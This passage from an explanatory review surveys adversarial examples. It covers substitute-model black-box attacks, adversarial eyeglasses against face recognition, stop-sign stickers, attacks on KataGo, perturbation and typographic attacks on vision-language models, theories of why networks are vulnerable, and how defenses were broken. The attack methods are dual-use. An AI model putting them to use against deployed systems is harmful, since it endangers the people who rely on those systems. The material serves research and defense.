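Goodfellow and his co-authors also tested whether training on random noise would protect a network from the attack. During training, they randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel, so the noisy images were as far from the originals as the adversarial ones. The network still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the original network. The noise almost never pointed in a harmful direction, so the network had little chance to learn from it.

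A shallow RBF network, a nonlinear model that gives confident answers only near stored points, behaved differently. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. This gives limited support to the earlier intuition about RBF classifiers. However, such a network generalizes poorly, and the deeper versions that the researchers tried to train had high error even on the training set.

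### Attacks through a substitute model

All these attackers could read the network's weights, except for Biggio's attacker with 100 PDF files. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gave the attacker only the labels that a remote target model returned. She starts with a few images, has the target label them and trains a substitute model on the results. She then uses the substitute's gradients to make a new image from each old one, moving it in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly. The target labels the new images too, and she retrains the substitute on the whole collection, which doubles each round. Random images did not work, the researchers thought, because such images were too unlike real inputs.

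The researchers uploaded the MNIST training images to MetaMind, a company that trained deep networks for its customers. MetaMind gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy but didn't disclose its design. They then trained substitute models to imitate it. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images, and adversarial examples made for it with ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's network 84.24% of the time. Another started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but its adversarial examples still fooled MetaMind's network 78.72% of the time. An attacker's substitute therefore needs decision boundaries similar to the target's, but it doesn't have to be a good classifier.

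The same method fooled models that Amazon and Google had trained on MNIST images. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. These attacks used 800 queries and a substitute model based on logistic regression, a linear method. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a form of logistic regression, which may be why the attack on it worked so well.

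These experiments showed that an attacker can fool a model without seeing its weights, but they did not test Google's own image recognition. Short descriptions can make the results sound more alarming than they were, because the researchers had created all three target models themselves, using data they uploaded. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service they used was meant for customers' own data, unlike Cloud Vision, which Google trained on its own large dataset.

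The change was also large, since ε = 0.3 moves each pixel by about 77 of 255 brightness levels. Against a network the researchers had trained locally, the success rate fell from 85% at ε = 0.5 to 22% at ε = 0.25. In 2016, black-box transfer was therefore reliable mainly for changes that a person would notice, though the person could still read the digit.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow then compared five kinds of classifier in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), training five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Adversarial examples made for one deep network fooled every other deep network at least 49% of the time, and those made for one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time. SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers were more resistant to examples made for other models of the same kind.

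When the researchers moved examples between kinds of model, the deep network was the hardest to fool. It misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of them, depending on which model they were made for, while the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%. This is some evidence that deep networks resist attacks made for simpler models. Part of the difference may come from the size of the changes, which averaged about 1% for examples made for the decision tree and 11.5% for most of the others. An attacker who expects a deep network can also use a deep network as the substitute model for making her examples.

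Combining several models did not solve the problem. An ensemble of all five kinds, which gave its members' most common answer, misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had earlier combined twelve maxout networks. Their ensemble had an error rate of 91.1% on examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples made against only one of the networks.

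### Printed glasses

Attacks on a physical scene have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and showed that a classifier could still mislabel the photos.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked face recognition with eyeglass frames. They computed a color pattern for the frames, printed it and wore them. The attack required full knowledge of the network. To build the networks they attacked, they kept the first 37 layers of a 39-layer network that outperformed people on a standard face recognition test, and trained new final layers to recognize particular people, including themselves. One version recognized 10 people with 97.43% accuracy and another recognized 143 with 96.75%.

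Three of the researchers wore the glasses, and each avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in 16.13%. In 2019 Sharif and colleagues reported frames that were less conspicuous and more robust.

This result is evidence against inferring robustness from human-level scores. A network built on layers from a model that had outperformed people at recognizing faces mistook a man in patterned glasses for an actress, an error few people would make. However, the test had only three wearers and little variation in pose and light.

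### Road signs and the dispute with Lu and colleagues

Conditions vary more on a road. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for one set of stickers that would work in many photographs of the same stop sign. They minimized

λ‖M·δ‖ + P + the average of loss(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) over the photographs xᵢ.

Here δ is the change, and the mask M restricts it to chosen areas of the sign, because an attacker can't alter the background. P penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce. Tᵢ fits the stickers to the angle and distance of each photograph, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The researchers used real photographs taken under different conditions, along with versions they had cropped, brightened or distorted by computer.

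The researchers shaped the mask like graffiti so that passersby who saw the stickers wouldn't suspect an attack. They then tested two classifiers of their own with a still camera at various distances and angles, and with a camera in a car driving toward the sign.

| Change to the sign | Classifier (accuracy on ordinary signs) | Success, still camera | Success, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN (91%) | 100% | 100% |
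| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN (91%) | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN (95.7%) | 80% | 87.5% |

In one of these attacks, stickers on a stop sign caused the classifier to label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. The experiment shows that a classifier can mislabel a clearly visible sign that a person would recognize. Because the stickers are plainly visible too, it doesn't show that an imperceptible change remains effective outdoors.

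In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued from experiments that physical attacks on road signs rarely survive realistic changes of viewpoint. Athalye's group and the road sign researchers soon produced attacks that did survive them, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

Lu and colleagues then tested the altered stop signs, using data that the road sign researchers had shared. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), published in October, they reported that the signs did not fool standard object detectors. A classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene and label it, checking many possible positions and sizes. A change that works for one crop may fail for another. The objection was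 serious because a self-driving car needs to find signs as well as name them.

Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had studied only classifiers and had since extended their method to a detector called YOLO, as described in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). In the same month, Lu and two of his co-authors published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They had been the main skeptics, but within five months of telling readers not to worry, they had produced the kind of attack they had doubted. They claimed that their examples were the first to fool detectors, which is doubtful because Eykholt and colleagues cite earlier digital attacks on detectors.

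Lu and colleagues were right that the original stickers did not fool detectors. They were also right to include the word "currently" in their title, because later attacks did fool them. Their negative results, like those of Šrndić and Laskov's experiment with copied PDF features, concerned particular attacks. Neither side tested a complete car, which could also use maps or several successive images to decide whether to stop.

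### Malware and speech

Deep networks failed in other fields too. Grosse and colleagues used gradients to attack a deep network that detected Android malware, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The attacker has to keep the malware working, as with PDF files.

Sharif and colleagues describe an attack by Carlini and colleagues in which a speech recognition system interprets sounds that people can barely understand, if at all, as specific commands. This reverses the usual attack, in which a person perceives the input correctly and the model doesn't. The person hears noise, which helps the attacker because the owner doesn't realize that the device has received a command.

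The finding therefore doesn't depend on photographs or on a particular network design. The changes an attacker can make vary from field to field, so success rates are hard to compare across fields.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of whether these systems failed because they weren't good enough at their tasks, since the best Go programs play far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent for KataGo, one of the strongest programs. They kept KataGo fixed and rewarded the opponent for beating it, so the opponent could learn to exploit KataGo's weaknesses.

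The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played so poorly that human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around one of the opponent's groups, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the stones. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs that the opponent had never trained against, and a skilled human player learned to use it without a computer's help.

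The opponent in these games may make any legal move, so the games contain no adversarial examples in the sense of small changes to an input. But the same distinction between average and worst-case performance applies. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it probably met few such rings, because a sensible player seldom creates one. It was still strong against ordinary opponents, just as AlexNet was accurate on ordinary photographs.

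In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against the attack: a version of KataGo trained on positions from the attack, another trained through repeated rounds against new opponents, and a program with a different network design. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, often with another form of the ring strategy.

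The results in Go refute the claim that superhuman skill is enough to make a system robust. Go should be an easy case for robustness, because the rules are fixed and the programs are far stronger than people and learn by playing against an opponent. Skill may still help against attackers, since a weaker program might lose to a wider range of strategies.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers have improved since AlexNet and the small digit classifiers, but in 2026 the defended classifiers in *VanillaBench* were still far less accurate under attack than on ordinary images. Many current systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words.

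Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested four families of these models (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma) on images with 49 kinds of distortion, most of them at several strengths. How bad a distortion looked was a poor predictor of how much it lowered accuracy. Mild "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if seen through textured glass, lowered accuracy on a set of questions about images by about 8 percentage points on average. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing and from stretching parts of the image.

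*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports substantial instability under even gentler changes, such as adding a border to an image or shifting it by a few pixels, with the pixels that leave one side reappearing on the other. These changes leave the picture's content intact, so the smoothness assumption remains unreliable for current models.

Nobody chose these distortions to exploit a particular model. An attacker who could use them would pick whichever one worked on a given image, so she would do at least as much damage as the distortions do on average. But many of them change pixel values by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, so the losses in accuracy can't be compared directly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

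The closest successors to the 2013 experiments compute a change for a specific model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) applies this method to four open models, three of which have between 2 and 7 billion parameters, judging by their names. The attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of an image and alters it step by step to disrupt the model's interpretation. The targeted version randomly pairs each of 1,000 images with another and tries to make the model describe the second image when it receives the first.

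Success is harder to define here than it was for Szegedy and colleagues, because a one-sentence description has no single correct wording. A judge therefore decides whether the new description still means the same as the old one or, in the targeted test, whether it matches the target image. If the judge treats a harmless rewording as a change of meaning, the measured success rate will be too high. The targeted test is less prone to this error, since a random rewording is unlikely to match the target image.

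Vision-language models can also read text in images, so an attacker can mislead them by adding words to a picture, which is called a typographic attack. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) includes such images in an audit of current models, including ordinary photographs with the name of a wrong class added as text. The attacker needs no gradients and doesn't try to hide the change. The attack closely resembles the spammer's trick of adding "campus" to a stock tip, since a person sees the extra word and still knows what the picture shows.

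## Competing explanations of the vulnerability

Researchers have known since 2013 that changes to an input computed to fool one network often fool another, but they still disagree about why. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that there was no consensus on the basic mechanism. The competing explanations lead to different expectations about whether anyone can build a robust classifier.

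| Proposed cause | Can a classifier be robust? |
|---|---|
| Networks respond too linearly | Yes, if it is more nonlinear, which makes training harder |
| Decision boundaries tilt toward the data | Yes, with suitable regularization |
| Too few training examples | Yes, with much more data |
| Models use predictive patterns that people can't see | Yes, if training discourages those patterns, perhaps at a cost in accuracy |
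| High-dimensional geometry | Only if errors are extremely rare or the classes are concentrated |
| Internal features overlap | Yes, if the network keeps them apart |

### Linear responses and tilted boundaries

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the extreme nonlinearity of DNNs creates rare pockets of error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that DNNs are too linear. Engineers choose units that respond almost linearly because they are easier to train with gradient descent. In such a model, as in the linear classifier with 10,000 features, small changes that push the output in the same direction add up, and their total effect grows with the number of inputs. They therefore expected more nonlinear models to resist adversarial examples better. They added that a large enough DNN can in principle keep its answer constant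 around every training point, but that ordinary training doesn't require it to.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the unaltered image's score also grows with the number of inputs. If an image has 50 times as many pixels and each is as informative as before, the score and the attacker's effect on it both grow 50-fold, so the attacker still needs the same change per pixel. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels. Linear SVMs had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took changes with an L2 length of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

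They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier, an SVM, learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning the right half gray, which anyone would notice.

Linearity and many dimensions are therefore not enough to cause the problem, although a change aligned with the model's weights is still far more effective than random noise. Linearity is most dangerous when the evidence about the class is spread thinly over many inputs, because as inputs are added, the score then grows more slowly than the attacker's effect on it.

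*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on DNNs. Many DNNs divide the input space into many small regions and are exactly linear within each one. A strict version of the explanation requires an image and its fast-gradient-sign copy to lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, which refutes the strict version, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. An approximate version could still be correct if the slopes change little between neighboring regions, and the success of single-step attacks suggests that the changes are often small.

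Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that images occupy a thin part of the input space and the decision boundary can lie very close to it. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, where the first is +1 or −1 depending on the class and the second is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of the first number plus 10 times the second makes no errors, but changing the second number by slightly more than 0.1 can reverse its answer. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number is equally accurate, and reversing its answer takes a change of more than 1. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with SVMs, stronger regularization prevented the strongest adversarial examples. But it can also reduce accuracy. The linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues found hardest to fool was also their least accurate.

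In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell developed a similar idea for curved surfaces. A low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space has many directions leading off it, and a classifier that is correct on the surface can misclassify points just off it. They proved that training on small balls around the examples uses data inefficiently. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

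### Too little data

How much more data does a robust classifier need? Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated this for a simple Gaussian model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise.

The learner has to estimate θ, a vector of d numbers with L2 norm √d. The noise in each number is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4).

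One training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. To withstand L∞ changes of size ε, it needs a number of examples n that satisfies

c·ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′·ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants and ε is neither extremely small nor above 1/4. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm when the noise is at its maximum. Apart from the logarithm, the requirement grows with the square root of the dimension. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, so it would need about seven times as many examples.

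A numerical example shows how the extra data help. Let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, and let every number in θ be +1 or −1. After one example, the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. The noise largely cancels on an ordinary input, and the score for the correct class averages 10,000. But an attacker who shifts every number in the input by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.1, or about 10,200, which is more than the average score. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of five and their average size falls to about 1.2, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 2,900.

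The need for extra training examples depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which every number is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but rounding each number to the nearer of the two values first removes this need, because it undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which may be why defenses did better on MNIST than on photographs.

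Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that, under attack, correctly classified nearly all its training images but only 47% of the test images. A shortage of training data would produce this gap, but the experiment does not show whether more data alone could close it, or how much would be needed.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

More data would not remove the vulnerability if it came from patterns that really do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

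E[y·f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed change:

E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Training for accuracy alone does not penalize a model for using non-robust features, even if people can't perceive them.

Their central experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
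2. For each training image, pick a class at random and alter the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the altered image with the new class. A picture may still look like a truck but now have the label "frog".
4. Train a new classifier on the relabeled images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier scored 63.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes, even though a person would see random labels in its training set and learn nothing from it.

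In a second version, the new label depended on the original class, so every truck, for example, was relabeled "frog". A classifier that learned from the visible content would then call real trucks frogs and get every test image wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% of them right. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
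|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class. This would explain transfer, since models trained on separate samples would learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabeled images of the second kind. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

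They also ran the reverse experiment, building training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with considerable robustness, so whether ordinary training produces a vulnerable model depends at least partly on the data.

Several researchers published objections. Gabriel Goh showed that visible features could leak into the randomly relabeled images and account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage is less likely to explain the second version of the experiment, where the visible content points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model can't learn to classify ordinary images, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable.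 According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the skeptics who responded in the journal *Distill* could not refute the experiment and instead replicated and extended it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness under only one kind of training. It proposes that a feature should count as useful only if it helps under several kinds of learning. This challenges the description of these patterns as real features of the world, but not the finding that a classifier can learn from them to label ordinary images.

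### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorems apply to every classifier, however it was trained. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the task of classifying points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the two nearest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. An attack can therefore succeed without leaving the surface on which the data lie, whereas in Tanay and Griffin's account it leaves that surface.

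In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. A region that covers even 1% of the surface must therefore come close to most other points. If a classifier has accuracy p on a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

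The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose units square their inputs, on unlimited data. It learned a perfect boundary, so the theorem did not apply to it. With a million training points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. When they started the network from a perfect boundary and kept training, the average loss fell and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of data.

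Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and lay an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from the digits to the errors was 1.3, so geometry alone would allow much more robustness. They said that their results do not make defense impossible.

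Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier gives every point in the cube a label, even points that look like static, and that no class is too concentrated. Let U be the highest density of a class compared with an even spread over the cube, and suppose the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of an error with probability at least

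1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula guarantees a probability of 99.97%. But the density U is 2³⁰⁷² for a class of CIFAR-10-sized images whose numbers are spread evenly over the lower half of their range. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, which is enough to change every number by a third of the brightness scale. Real images are more orderly than these, since neighboring pixels are usually similar. The guarantee is also much weaker in the L∞ norm. At a budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative probability even when U = 1.

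Shafahi and colleagues also proved that high dimension alone does not make classifiers more vulnerable. If every MNIST pixel becomes a block of identical pixels, the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's own L2 length. In experiments, they found that classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than classifiers of MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same number of dimensions, probably because photographs vary in more complicated ways. They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

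*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the same geometry to noisy copies of an image, so it needs no assumption about how images are distributed. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the copies when the noise added to each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.1. At least half the copies then lie within L2 distance 0.23 of an input the classifier mislabels, while the noise itself has an L2 length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. This guarantee covers the noisy copies but not necessarily the clean image.

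Geometry can also produce adversarial examples in untrained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that they exist in various image networks with random weights, so learned patterns can't be the only cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, presents the sphere results as a warning and expresses doubt that they explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

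### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Defended models usually classify ordinary images less accurately. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave an example in which no classifier can avoid this trade-off, even with unlimited data. The label y is again +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is about 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so each one alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99% of the time.

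An attacker who may change each feature by 2η can shift all the weak features to look as if they came from the other class. An input whose strong feature is correct then looks like a member of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such members make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look like them. Those attacked inputs are 95% of the total, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without this attack.

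*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that some of these altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because the other label may really be more likely once the weak features have moved that far.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes in four datasets.

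| Images | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the budget. If the classes really are that far apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible member is perfectly accurate and robust, because a change within the budget can't bring an image closer to another class than to its own.

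This proof shows that such a classifier exists, but using it requires knowing every possible member of each class. The distances were also measured between sampled images, which tend to be far apart in high dimensions. The concentric spheres are well separated too, yet the network trained on 50 million points had adversarial examples.

Yang and colleagues found that the trade-off persisted in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, so most of its test errors under attack came from failure to generalize. With TRADES, a related method, adding dropout (randomly switching off units during training) raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. This supports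 their view that current training methods are at least partly responsible for the trade-off.

### Comparison with people

Human vision seems to be evidence that a system can be both accurate and robust, but this evidence is limited because people have never faced a white-box attack. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so researchers can only show people images made to fool machines.

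*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial images that transferred strongly between models also influenced the choices of people who had only a short time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that subtle changes influenced people. If people respond even slightly to the same patterns as machines, some of those patterns probably carry real information, as Ilyas and colleagues propose. The effect on people's choices is still much weaker than the effect on DNNs, which make confident errors.

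In other experiments, people guessed how a machine would label an image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they often guessed correctly, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes their guesses as well above chance for most images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines, which seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as color. After the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Guessing a machine's label is also a different task from perceiving the image the same way, so these experiments provide less evidence about shared perception than the studies of subtle changes do.

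### Features that share neurons

Researchers have recently proposed superposition as a cause. They often describe a layer of a network as representing each feature by a direction in the space of its outputs. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and activating one feature partly activates others. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap by 0.1 with the direction for "ostrich". Raising each of them by 0.2 raises "ostrich" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, even if the picture contains no ostrich. As in the linear explanation, many small effects add up to a large one, but here they come from internal features instead of pixels.

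Gorton and Lewis propose superposition as a major cause of the vulnerability, and perhaps the primary one. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. Adversarial training alters much else in a network, so the ResNet18 result is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments on small models.

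*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to this overlap. It leaves open whether networks suppress the interference with nonlinear operations or use it, which Prieto and colleagues suggested in 2026. If superposition is the main cause, a robust network would probably need more neurons or fewer features.

### Which explanations are compatible

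Most of these explanations can be true together. The linear explanation describes how many small changes add up, while non-robust features and superposition are two accounts of what those changes amount to. Tsipras and colleagues' example combines the linear explanation with non-robust features, since its linear classifier relies on thousands of weak but real clues. If a classifier makes errors, geometry explains why they lie close to ordinary inputs. It doesn't explain why the classifier makes them, so it is compatible with any of the other explanations.

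Data shortage and non-robust features are separate causes of adversarial vulnerability, and a real network can suffer from both. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the attacker exploits noise that more examples would average out. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the weak features remain predictive no matter how much data the learner has. Nakkiran's examples also show that some adversarial changes don't exploit any useful pattern.

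The theorems on the trade-off don't contradict each other either, because they concern different data. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the classes overlap, while Yang and colleagues assume that they are separated. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case with non-robust features where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Photographs may be like that, and the trade-off would then come from training methods and limited data.

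The strongest versions of the explanations conflict. Tanay and Griffin's black and white images show that linearity in high dimensions is not enough to cause the vulnerability. Superposition is hard to defend as the only cause unless it can explain the relabeling experiment, because a new network should not learn to recognize real frogs from accidental overlaps in another network. That experiment is the best evidence for any single cause, since it tested a surprising prediction on real photographs, but it does not show how much of the vulnerability comes from non-robust features.

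## How defenses were believed, tested and broken

Researchers proposed defenses against adversarial examples without waiting for an agreed explanation. They had written several hundred papers on defenses by August 2019, and other researchers had quickly broken most of the proposals, according to Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, has taken part in most of the large tests of defenses. The sequence was usually the same:

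1. Researchers change a classifier, its training or its input in a way that should make it robust.
2. They run existing attacks on it, and most of the attacks fail.
3. They report the share of images that survived as the classifier's robust accuracy.
4. Other researchers work out why the attacks failed and design an adaptive attack that avoids the obstacle. Accuracy under attack collapses, often to nearly zero.

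### What a failed attack can show

The mistake is in step 3. Robust accuracy depends on the worst change allowed, but an attack tries only some changes to an image x and returns one of them, δ_A. With 1(·) equal to 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one,

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + δ) = y) ≤ 1(f(x + δ_A) = y).

Averaging both sides over the test images gives the robust accuracy on the left and the measured accuracy on the right. If the attack stays within the budget, the measured accuracy can overestimate the robust accuracy but can't underestimate it.

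Running more attacks can therefore lower the estimate of robust accuracy but never raise it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, another fools it on 30, and 10 images are on both lists. The first attack alone gives an estimate of 60%, and the second alone gives 70%. Together they fool the classifier on 60 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate under their twenty-step attack, and RobustBench now lists a version of it at 44.04%. The small drop suggests that the original estimate was close to the network's true robust accuracy. A defense that has withstood only old attacks may have a true robust accuracy of zero.

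### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. The method changes the last step of a network, the softmax, which turns a score zᵢ for each class into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. She then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities, and sets T back to 1 when using it. Papernot and colleagues expected training on the more even probabilities to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in the image. On one of their networks, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95% to below 0.5%.

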